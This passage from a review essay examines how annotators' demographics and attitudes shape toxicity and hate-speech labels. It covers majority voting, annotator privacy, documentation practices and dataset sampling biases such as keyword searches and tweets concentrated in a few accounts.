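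For the racist posts, attitudes predicted ratings much better than identity did. People with stronger racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and people who thought hate speech harmful found them more offensive (0.45). Women rated the posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did, and Black annotators rated them 0.30 more offensive than white annotators did. These gaps are equivalent to correlations of about 0.16 and 0.10. Racist beliefs therefore account for about 26% of the variation between annotators' average ratings, compared with 2 or 3% for gender and 1% for race.

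Some of this advantage comes from the method. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism is no big deal, and the questionnaire measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists. People who agree with the post tend to find it inoffensive and score high on the questionnaire, so the correlation partly comes from measuring the same opinion twice. Participants also rated the posts before answering the questionnaire, and may have wanted their answers to appear consistent with their ratings.

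The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. A pool of 173 people labelled 571 posts, with six people per post, and the analysis gave each person their own baseline. For racist posts, only three attitudes still had significant or nearly significant associations with the ratings: racist beliefs, belief in the harm of hate speech and support for unrestricted speech. Race, gender and political leaning no longer had a detectable association. This matches the pattern in the reanalysis of POPQUORN, though the sample was even smaller.

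Conservative annotators rated racist posts as less offensive than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more offensive. A difference in general strictness can't explain these opposite results, and correcting each annotator's labels for it would leave both tendencies in place. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API's scores for racist posts were closer to the ratings of annotators with strong racist beliefs.

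Maurer and colleagues found attitudes that mattered in their other two datasets. D3CODE contains toxicity ratings of online comments by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. Maurer and colleagues divided these people at random into two halves that had rated the same comments. How important people think it is to protect others from harm was the only trait that mattered on its own in both halves. In a large toxicity dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues released in 2021, the two that did were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether the annotator thought it should be removed. Both questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers explain little about why people differ.

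### The ecological fallacy

Even a well-established difference between groups may not help to predict what a particular member will do. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but this does not mean that every white annotator is.

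One experiment tested how much knowing annotators' demographic groups helps predict their individual labels. It used part of Kumar's dataset, with 111,780 labels from 5,002 people who had labelled about 22 comments each. The baseline model combined a language model shared by all annotators with a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's labelling habits. It was tested on predicting the same people's labels for comments it had not seen. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third version had the same extra layers but assigned people to the groups at random.

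The table gives the average F1 scores, in percent, for four groups.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Ages 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Ages 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between versions was significant. Including age improved the result for the youngest annotators by one point, but the random groups used as a control produced the same improvement, so it is not evidence that knowing their age helps.

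However, this test made it hard for demographics to improve predictions, because the program had already seen more than a dozen of each person's own labels. Knowing a person's age adds little once their past labels are known. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that a group average can still serve as a first guess about a person.

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried this with annotators whose labels were not in the training data. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels by 2,614 people, covering sentiment, offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained the language model Llama 3 in four ways: on the text alone, on the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, on the text plus an identification number for the annotator, and on the text plus both.

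Demographics slightly improved predictions for annotators who also appeared in the training data. The annotator's identification number improved them far more, and adding demographics to it brought no further gain. For new annotators, the model did about as well with the text alone as it did with demographics added.

Demographics helped the model predict labels from annotators in its training data, but not from new annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of traits to recognise individuals. In the offensiveness data, for example, only one annotator was a Black man aged 60 to 69 with a college degree, so his profile identified him, while 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree. When the researchers compared people with unique and common profiles, nearly all the improvement came from the unique ones. The model had learned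 how certain people label, but little about how age or gender affects labels.

Alternatively, as Orlikowski and colleagues suggest, people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences, which may influence their labels more strongly. That would not explain why demographics did not help with new annotators, some of whom also had rare profiles.

Studies disagree on whether annotators' demographics help predict their individual ratings. *When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found that demographics improved predictions, while annotator identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models might explain the conflict, but nobody has yet shown which.

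### A small share of variance and a large gap

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for why demographics seem to matter in some studies and not in others. They divide each label into three parts:

label = item baseline + demographic shift + personal residual,

or, for text *i* and annotator *j*,

yᵢⱼ = c(xᵢ) + δ(xᵢ, zⱼ) + εᵢⱼ.

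The label y is 1 if the annotator calls text x offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline c is the share of a broad pool of people who would call x offensive. The shift δ is the share of people with the annotator's demographic profile z who would call x offensive, minus c. The residual ε is everything else, including Ruth's severity, Mia's beliefs and any slips. Suppose 40% of people find a text offensive, and 52% of Karl's group do. If Karl calls it offensive, his label of 1 is the sum of a baseline of 0.40, a shift of 0.12 and a residual of 0.48.

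How labels shift depends on the text as well as the annotator's group. Overall, Japanese annotators in D3CODE were less likely than others to call texts offensive. But Wang and colleagues describe a post on a historically sensitive topic that a Japanese annotator found offensive although the majority did not.

They then measured how much of the variation between labels of the same text each demographic trait explained. No single trait explained more than 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES, a dataset in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. They also compared pairs of annotators from the same group with pairs from different groups. Overall, pairs agreed on 63 to 71% of labels, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

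These numbers make demographics look unimportant, but a small share of variance can hide a large gap. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of annotators call a text toxic and that they come from two groups of equal size. The variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the division into two groups explains 6.2% of it, the variance between the groups is 0.0149. Its square root is 0.12, so the groups stand about 12 points either side of the average, at roughly 28% and 52%. (The D3CODE figure may belong to a trait with many more than two groups, such as country, so this is not an estimate for men and women or for young and old.)

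A gap of 24 points would substantially affect a dataset's gold labels. With three annotators and a majority vote, the text would be labeled toxic 19% of the time if all three came from the more tolerant group, and 53% of the time if all three came from the other group.

Yet knowing an annotator's group would hardly help to predict that person's label. Without knowing the group, the best guess is always "not toxic", which is right 60% of the time. Knowing it, we would guess "toxic" for the group that chooses that label 52% of the time and "not toxic" for the group that chooses "toxic" 28% of the time, and be right 62% of the time. Agreement between pairs of annotators would also differ little. With two equally sized groups, same-group pairs agree more often than mixed pairs by the square of the gap, so the 24-point gap would change agreement by only about 6 points. Poor prediction of individual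 labels from demographics is therefore weak evidence that groups label alike.

Averages bring group differences out more clearly because personal residuals cancel. If the residuals have variance σ² and are independent of each other, their average over *n* annotators has variance σ²/*n*. The expected squared error when a model predicts the average label is

error in estimating the baseline and shift + σ²/*n*.

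Demographic information can reduce only the first term. Suppose it lowers that term from 0.02 to 0.01, and σ² is 0.20. The total error for a single annotator then falls from 0.22 to 0.21, which is easy to miss. For the average of 20 annotators, it falls by a third, from 0.03 to 0.02.

Wang and colleagues tested this on D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. They asked nine language models to predict whether an annotator would find a text offensive. They gave the models either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographic profile and an instruction to reason about how the profile might matter. They scored the predictions person by person, then averaged within demographic groups, then averaged over all annotators of a text. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive cases and its accuracy on inoffensive cases.

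| Level | Balanced accuracy, text only | Balanced accuracy, with profile | Squared error, text only | Squared error, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.587 | 0.588 | – | – |
| Group | 0.630 | 0.639 | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| All annotators | 0.673 | 0.690 | 0.191 | 0.128 |

The benefit grows with averaging, as the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the task instead of only giving them instructions. For these models, profiles made individual predictions slightly less accurate but again reduced the squared error for groups and for all annotators.

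Knowledge about groups may not have produced the whole improvement. A model given only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so the average of its answers is near 0 or 1 even when people are evenly divided. Giving it a different profile each time varies its answers and moves the average towards the middle, which could reduce the squared error even if the profiles were wrong. A comparison with shuffled profiles, like the random groups of Orlikowski and colleagues, would have separated the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

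Their own analysis partly supports this doubt. From the text alone, models predicted that 37% of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, but only 17% did. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share dropped to 26%, apparently because the profiles led the models to allow for more disagreement.

There is also some evidence that the models capture real differences between groups. Models that reasoned about profiles were better than the others at identifying which groups generally object more. On texts where a group departed from its usual tendency, models given only instructions predicted the direction of the departure better than chance, but by less than four percentage points.

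### Polarization

An average rating can also hide a split among annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studies polarization, which is high when ratings cluster at two separate points on the scale. Its measure divides the rise to the second peak by the height of the main peak. If five of ten annotators rate a comment 1, one rates it 2 and four rate it 5, polarization is 4/5, or 0.8. If the four who chose 5 are all women and the others are all men, neither group is polarized on its own, and gender accounts for the split.

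Men and women can disagree about individual comments even when their average ratings match. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the two comments gives both groups the same mix of high and low ratings. Men's and women's ratings in POPQUORN do not differ on average, but they could still differ in this way. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore calculate polarization for each comment before averaging over the dataset.

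Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first asked whether some grouping of the annotators could always explain the polarization. In Kumar's dataset and the one by Sap and colleagues, where comments mostly have five or six annotators, they checked every possible group of three or more annotators for one without internal polarization. Some comments had no such group. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, for instance, any three of them are still split. They call this inherent polarization, because no trait of the annotators present, known or unknown, can explain it. They found none in two DICES datasets, where each conversation has roughly 70 to 120 annotators.

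Much of this contrast follows from arithmetic. On a five-point scale, any 11 people must include three who gave the same rating, and those three form a group without polarization. Inherent polarization is therefore impossible with 11 or more annotators, whatever the text. The finding is a good reason to collect more labels per comment, but disagreement over the comments in the smaller datasets may still have a social cause. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that the few people who labelled a comment may not have included anyone from the relevant group.

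They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to attribute polarization to groups reliably, since adding more made the results only slightly more stable. Most datasets have three to five annotators per comment, while DICES has well over 20. The figure of 20 comes largely from DICES, the only one of their datasets with that many annotators, and most of its conversations caused little polarization.

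To attribute polarization to a group of annotators, the researchers compare polarization within that group with polarization within random groups of the same size. They conclude that gender and race are consistent sources of polarization, but their results are more mixed. African American annotators differed significantly from random groups in three of the four datasets, but the score was −0.04 in one DICES dataset and 0.09 in the other. Differences for men and women were significant in only two datasets. The largest score, 0.53 for transgender annotators in Kumar's dataset, is based on 31 annotations.

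The significance test may also be too lenient. As Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe it, the test compares a group's score with the mean score of many random groupings. Drawing more random groupings makes the estimate of that mean more precise, so a score well within their normal range can still come out as significant. They tried a permutation test, which would have compared the score with the whole range, but it took too much computing power.

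### Why the results conflict

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's method does not account for each annotator's personal baseline, which may be why they find effects of race and gender where Maurer and colleagues do not. In the smaller DICES dataset, the same 123 people judged all 350 conversations, so a few unusual annotators can give their group a distinctive score across hundreds of conversations. The random groups used for comparison change from one conversation to the next, which reduces those annotators' influence. The two teams also measure different things, and a group can be divided internally without its average differing from other groups' averages.

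Sap and colleagues' first study found differences by race and gender that personal baselines do not explain, because it used one average per person for each type of post and so counted nobody more than once. But it was also larger, with 641 participants compared with 262 in the offensiveness part of POPQUORN. If about 13% of those 262 were Black, as in the US population, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between Black and white annotators would have a standard error of almost 0.2 and would usually go undetected.

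How much labels depend on the annotator probably also depends on the texts. Black annotators have a particular reason to object to a post that belittles Black people, but not to an ordinary rude comment on Reddit. Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to be more useful in datasets where the texts concern the annotators' own groups, and noted in 2023 that Kumar's dataset uses a broad notion of toxicity. Studies of annotators' gender and age also vary in whether the texts concern the annotators' own groups.

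Some of the conflict may be due to chance. When Maurer and colleagues separately analysed two random halves of D3CODE's annotators, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both, although each half had more than 2,000 people and had rated the same comments. For example, abusive words affected Egyptian annotators' ratings differently from those of Americans, the comparison group, in only one half. A researcher who had recruited only that half could have reported a cultural difference that would not have appeared in the other.

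## Unrecorded annotators and merged labels

The third premise of the argument is that datasets do not record or balance who the annotators were. Researchers can compare the labels of younger and older annotators only if they have the annotators' ages. Surveys can only count what researchers published, and some teams will have collected ages and genders without releasing them. Anyone who downloads those datasets still cannot compare labels by age or gender.

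### How often researchers describe their annotators

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of their 135 hate-speech datasets (58%). Thirty-three datasets came with annotators' ages and 33 with their genders, about a quarter in each case. Only three came with political leanings, although Sap and colleagues found that attitudes can predict ratings better than gender or race.

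Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers. Papers reported annotators' ages for 0.8% of tasks and their genders for 1.0% in 2018 to 2021, compared with 7.3% and 8.3% in 2022 to 2025. The model's answers about age and gender matched human-checked answers in 62 of 64 test tasks, so the percentages are approximate, but reporting is clearly rare.

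These rates are far below those for hate speech, probably because the audit includes tasks such as rating the fluency of machine translations, for which few researchers would think to ask annotators their age. The audit has no separate rate for emotion or sentiment datasets. It groups them with toxicity, humour, propaganda and other subjective topics. Papers in this group described annotators' demographics only somewhat more often than other papers did.

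Datasets on argument quality, which is also subjective, have similar gaps. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 of them, including 18 with labels collected automatically from websites.

| Survey | Material | No information on annotators | Age given | Gender given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 135 hate-speech datasets | 78 | 33 | 33 |
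| Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2018–2021 | 766 annotation tasks | – | 6 | 8 |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2022–2025 | 1,901 annotation tasks | – | 138 | 157 |
| Romberg and colleagues | 103 argument-quality datasets | 45 | 18 | 11 |

Romberg and colleagues found even fewer datasets, only five, whose creators chose annotators to balance a characteristic such as gender or political ideology. The creators of 22 datasets used students or whoever else was available.

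A well-documented dataset can still be unbalanced. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present Haber and colleagues' 2023 dataset of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. Its 14 annotators were ten women and four men, eight of them aged 18 to 29 and six aged 30 to 39. Nobody aged 40 or over labelled any of the 15,000 comments. Because the ages are reported, users know to be careful with comments about older people.

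Researchers also often leave out how closely their annotators agreed. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, reviewed 28 datasets suitable for training classifiers that can give a text several hate-speech labels. They found both a measure of agreement and its value for 13 datasets, and a value without the name of the measure for another five. One of those five, a dataset on misogyny, has an agreement of 0.81. That would be a high kappa, but raw agreement of 0.81 could be no better than chance if misogynous posts were rare.

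### Four levels of release

Teams that record details about their annotators still have to decide how much to publish. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release. The most common contains only the gold label for each text. A more detailed release gives the share of annotators who chose each label, as Jigsaw did for one of its toxicity datasets. Other teams publish each annotator's labels under an anonymous number, and a few add the annotators' demographics or their answers to questions about values and experiences.

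| Release | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label only | Training and testing on the merged answer | Finding disputed texts, checking agreement, trying another merging rule |
| Share of votes for each label | Finding disputed texts, changing the threshold | Telling whether the same people dissent each time |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | Measuring each annotator's severity, finding annotators who label alike | Comparing men with women, or young with old |
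| Annotator-level labels with demographics | Comparing groups | Studying traits nobody asked about, or groups with very few members |

Unlike annotator-level labels, vote shares don't show who cast each vote. Suppose the same five people label 100 comments, and every comment gets exactly one vote for "toxic". One unusually strict annotator may have cast all 100 of those votes, or each of the five may have cast 20. The first case suggests a problem with one person, and the second suggests that people object to different things. In both cases, the published share is one vote in five for every comment.

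Personal baselines, like those in the reanalysis of POPQUORN, also need annotator-level labels, as do models that predict each annotator's answers. However, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that these models generally work better for annotators who tend to agree with others.

Few datasets reach the two more detailed levels. Romberg and colleagues found annotator-level labels for 24 of their 103 datasets. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that as of 2024 only a few datasets with unmerged labels included information about their annotators, but that researchers have released more data since.

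### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 15% of the annotator pool finds a text toxic and nobody else does. The text might be a joke about care homes, and the 15% might be the older annotators. If five annotators are a random draw from a large pool, the probability that exactly *k* of them object is

P(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. A majority needs at least three objectors. Adding up the probabilities for three, four and five gives about 2.7%. The probability that at least one of the five objects is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. More often than not, then, somebody on the panel sees the problem, and the vote nearly always overrules them.

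Hiring more annotators per text makes this worse. With three annotators, the majority marks the text as toxic 6.1% of the time. With nine, it does so only 0.6% of the time, although 77% of nine-person panels include at least one annotator who marks the text as toxic. A representative pool does not help either, because the pool in the example is already representative if older people make up 15% of the population.

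The example is extreme because it assumes that the group is unanimous and that nobody outside it objects. If instead 60% of the group and 10% of everyone else found the text toxic, a random panel of five would mark it as toxic about 4% of the time, but a panel drawn only from the group would do so 68% of the time.

The final label also depends on the merging rule. Wang and colleagues found that a simple majority decided the labels in 48 hate-speech datasets, while 27 teams brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool, eight settled disagreements in meetings, and nine discarded disputed texts. In the original example, a team that discarded disputed texts would throw out the joke about care homes 56% of the time and label it harmless in nearly all other cases.

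A lower threshold would preserve the minority view more often, but it would also cause more texts to be labeled toxic by mistake. The table compares the text that 15% of people find toxic with one that nobody finds toxic but that each annotator has a 5% chance of marking toxic by accident.

| Votes needed out of five | Marked toxic: 15% of people object | Marked toxic: accidents only |
|---|---|---|
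| Three (majority) | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Two | 16% | 2.3% |
| One | 56% | 23% |

Most comments are harmless, so a rule that wrongly marks 23% of them would ruin a dataset. Majority voting is popular because it removes slips effectively, but it cannot distinguish a slip from a minority view. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) raises the same problem for proposals to keep every annotator's answer, and also raises the question of how to handle racist or sexist opinions. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with a slur may also be in the minority, and few people would want a toxicity classifier to learn from that person.

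Whether 2.7% is too low depends on what the label should record. If annotators are applying a platform's written policy, the 15% may have misread it. If the label should describe how readers react, "not toxic" leaves out the objections of roughly one reader in seven.

Romberg and colleagues found three datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others, which removes dissent before any vote takes place. This filters out careless workers, but it can also exclude the only 70-year-old annotator. Agreement among the remaining annotators then rises, which makes the labels look better. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that higher agreement can come from less diverse annotations and does not necessarily mean more meaningful labels.

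### Agreement with the majority label

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how well majority labels represent the annotators in three datasets: a hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators that Díaz and colleagues had built to study age bias, and GoEmotions. They calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts for hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and six of the GoEmotions emotions.

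For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. The majority label for joy represented most annotators about equally well. In the sentiment data, more than 450 people, around a third, had very low agreement with the majority.

Kappa can be low simply because a category is rare, so these annotators may have agreed with most of the majority's decisions and disagreed only about which few comments express disgust. But those are the comments a disgust classifier learns from.

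Some GoEmotions annotators labelled only a handful of comments, so chance could easily have made their kappa high or low. Kappa also overstates how well annotators agreed with the others, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label and most texts had only three to five annotators.

Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a label as the majority label if at least half of a text's annotators chose it. The sentiment dataset has about four labels per text, and when four annotators split two against two, both labels meet this definition. They do not explain how they broke such ties.

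Prabhakaran and colleagues then compared demographic groups in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women. They did not compare age groups.

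The racial gap is small compared with the differences within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, then in about 55% of random pairings of a white and a Black annotator, the white annotator would have the higher agreement with the majority.

It is also unclear whether the gap is statistically significant. The overall test for racial differences gave F(2, 2387) = 3.77 and p = 0.02. The second number in the brackets should equal the number of annotators minus the number of groups, so three racial groups would mean 2,390 annotators, but the dataset has only 1,481. The analysis may have counted some people more than once, or the number may be a misprint. If the same averages and spread came from 1,481 separate people, F would fall to about 2.3 and p would rise to about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

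Fleisig and colleagues cite this result and attribute it to the small number of Black annotators in typical pools. The majority-vote example shows how that could happen, but Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test the explanation. A group that made more random errors would also agree less with the majority, even if it held the same views as everyone else.

The absence of a gender gap is just as hard to interpret. If a pool is half men and half women, and the two groups read some texts differently, the majority may side with each about equally often. Men and women would then have the same average kappa even though they label differently. This kind of test shows which group's labels tend to match the majority, not whether the groups disagree with each other.

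Prabhakaran and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern annotators and the only non-binary one. Researchers can learn almost nothing about groups this small, even from a dataset with full demographics.

### The case against collecting demographics

Prabhakaran and colleagues want researchers to release annotators' demographics, but only where they can do so responsibly. The main danger is that somebody could work out who an annotator is.

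Removing names is not enough to keep annotators anonymous. Kumar's toxicity dataset has no annotator IDs, but it includes annotators' race, gender, education, politics, and whether they are LGBT or parents, along with answers about their online habits. Fleisig and colleagues found that more than 91% of the distinct combinations of answers each belonged to only one annotator. A unique combination can be used to link all of that person's ratings. It does not reveal a name by itself, but a colleague who knew a few facts about an annotator might find their entry and learn their sexual orientation and their opinion of every comment they rated.

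Members of small teams are even easier to identify. In the dataset by Haber and colleagues, four of the 14 annotators each gave an ethnicity or home region that no one else gave, such as Javanese or from Flores. Anyone who knew the team could probably match these details to a person. Fleisig and colleagues add that people in a country that persecutes their group may not be safe identifying themselves to a research project at all.

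Broad demographic categories make annotators harder to identify but remove information. If a team publishes ages only as "under 40" and "40 or over", it is harder to single out a 72-year-old, but also harder to check whether people in their seventies object to "old lady" more than people in their forties do. Fleisig and colleagues warn that coarse questionnaires can erase the experiences of smaller groups and of people who belong to several groups at once. The people whose views a majority vote is most likely to hide are therefore often the hardest to describe without making them identifiable.

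Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' age and gender for subjective tasks, but say that nobody should press researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. Since many differences between annotator groups are small or unproven, a team labelling ordinary product reviews could reasonably decide not to ask for this information, although if every team did the same, nobody could find out where the differences are large.

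### Documentation and less intrusive questions

Dataset creators can reduce the risk by describing their annotators as a group, without linking anyone's traits to their labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend two existing formats for this, data statements, which describe a language dataset and the people behind it, and datasheets, which are similar documents for datasets in general. They want these documents to explain how a team recruited and selected its annotators, how it assigned texts to them, and what it did to make the group diverse.

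A sentence such as "eight annotators were aged 18 to 29 and six were 30 to 39" shows that there were no older annotators, without exposing anyone's opinions. This is most of what a user needs to find demographic gaps. It doesn't show whether the two age groups labelled differently, because that requires each person's age next to their labels. A team could make the comparison itself and publish only the averages, but other researchers could not then check for personal baselines or counting errors like the possible one in the sentiment analysis.

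Formal requirements to document annotators may also have only a limited effect. In 2022, natural language processing conferences introduced a checklist to get authors to reflect on data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of relevant details, such as recruitment, training and pay, that papers reported for each annotation task. The share was already rising before 2022 and rose more slowly afterwards. Reporting of age and gender increased between the two periods, but only from about 1% to about 8%, and the study cannot show whether the checklist was responsible.

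Another option is to ask annotators for information they mind sharing less. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model on Kumar's dataset to predict how offensive each annotator would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average size of its errors.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and full demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers about online habits and opinions | 0.79 |
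| Text, full demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |

Three facts about an annotator therefore worked about as well as the full set of demographics, so researchers could avoid asking people about their sexuality, religion and politics. They would still have to ask about race. Another of the three questions, whether the annotator thinks toxic posts are a problem, is close to asking how that person will label toxic posts.

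The match at 0.79 may also be partly luck. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model only one fact about each annotator, its error was 1.0 with gender and 0.98 with age, both worse than with no facts. An irrelevant fact should not make predictions that much worse, so the results probably vary between training runs by about as much as the improvements in the table.

Even good predictions would not show who was missing from the annotator pool. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the social media a person uses may correlate with age, so asking about it gives partial information without confirming anyone's age. This protects annotators' privacy, but a team that asked only such questions could not say whether anyone over 70 had labelled the joke about care homes.

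## Where the texts come from

A classifier could fail because the texts it was trained on differ from the texts people use it on, even if the dataset recorded every annotator's age and gender. The fourth premise concerns this mismatch, called domain skew.

The mismatch can come from the platform. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that more than half the comments in a popular toxicity dataset from Wikipedia are about running Wikipedia. It can also come from the topics. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, report that "Hollywood" is one of the words that best predict abuse in a hate-speech dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. A few writers may account for much of a dataset, as in the one by Waseem and Hovy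 described below. The period matters too. GoEmotions ends in January 2019, so none of its comments mention Covid.

A dataset can also contain too many positive cases, meaning texts with the label the classifier is trained to detect. In the Twitter dataset that Davidson and colleagues built in 2017, 83% of the tweets count as offensive or hateful, according to Yin and Zubiaga (2022), *Hidden behind the obvious*. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets.

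### Keyword sampling

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains little of it. If 0.5% of tweets are abusive, annotators have to read 200,000 random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe two ways around this. In boosted random sampling, researchers start with a random sample and then add texts that are likely to be toxic. For the Wikipedia dataset, for instance, they added comments by blocked users. In topic-biased sampling, researchers search from the start for particular words or subjects. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) still describes searching for a fixed list of abusive words as typical, and warns that it makes the texts less diverse.

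If the search list consists of slurs, almost every text in the dataset will contain one. Davidson and colleagues searched with such a list, and 24,563 of their 24,783 tweets contain a slur or swearword. Of the 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech, only 22 contain neither. A classifier therefore has only those 22 to learn from about implicit abuse, which uses no abusive words. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman".

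Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT separately on this dataset and two others. Each of the three resulting models tended to classify any text without a slur or swearword as harmless.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* tried to avoid the problem by dropping the keyword filter. The researchers ran several existing classifiers over a random collection of tweets, and annotators labelled a selection of the tweets that at least one classifier scored as likely to be hateful. The researchers then trained BERT on most of the labelled tweets and tested it on the rest.

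| Test tweets | With a known hate word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets that BERT found | 55% | 27% |
| Harmless tweets that BERT wrongly flagged | 17% | 4% |

The 27% figure is rough because it represents only 4 of 15 tweets. But the pattern suggests that the model relied on hate words even though nobody had used them to select the tweets. One likely reason is that the classifiers that picked the candidate tweets were trained on keyword-based datasets. Only about 13% of the hateful tweets they found contained no known hate word.

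One advantage of slur-heavy data is that it can include harmless uses of slurs. Davidson and colleagues' dataset has almost 4,000 harmless tweets containing a slur or swearword, and they told their annotators not to judge a tweet by its words alone. The model that Yin and Zubiaga trained on it wrongly flagged harmless uses of such words much less often than the models trained on the other two datasets. So keyword searches do the most harm when annotators also treat the keywords as proof of abuse.

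### Three accounts and a cooking show

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for 17 terms over two months. Some terms were insults, but others were topics that attracted abuse, such as "MKR", the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants were a frequent target. They labelled 16,914 tweets, 3,383 of them as sexist and 1,972 as racist.

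This search found a lot of implicit abuse. Only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a word from Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon of abusive words. A simple classifier still reached an F1 score of 80.5 on this dataset, compared with 71.8 and 70.4 on two others collected by topic, even though implicit abuse should be hard to detect.

The classifier had learned the topics. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so words like "football", "commentator" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were. When they removed 25 such words from the dataset, the F1 score fell to 74.7.

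The classifier could also learn to recognise particular writers. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. (One of the two, called "Yes You're Sexist", may have been quoting other people's sexism, in which case the tweets had more authors than the count suggests.)

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete collected the tweets that were still online in late 2018. One account had written 44% of the sexist tweets in this collection, and another had written 96% of the racist ones. The researchers calculated that a program could reach an F1 score of 87% just by recognising these two accounts and labelling all other tweets harmless.

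Arango and colleagues then re-examined two neural networks with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both original studies had let information from the test tweets leak into the training data. Without the leak, the scores fell to 73% and 80%. When Arango and colleagues also made sure that nobody's tweets appeared in both the training and test data, the scores fell to 44% and 35%, and the networks detected 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. The new writers probably also wrote about different subjects, so the test does not separate the effect of writers from that of topics.

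As a remedy, Arango and colleagues limited each account to 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They tested the retrained networks on a third dataset, which contained tweets about immigrants and women. The F1 score for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one network and from 22% to 62% for the other, although the new training set was half the size of the original.

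But after the change, the networks also wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets as hateful, up from 4% and 7%. Averaged over hateful and harmless tweets, the F1 scores rose only from 47% to 52% and 54%. Spreading the tweets over more writers may well have helped, but much of the apparent gain came from flagging more tweets of both kinds.

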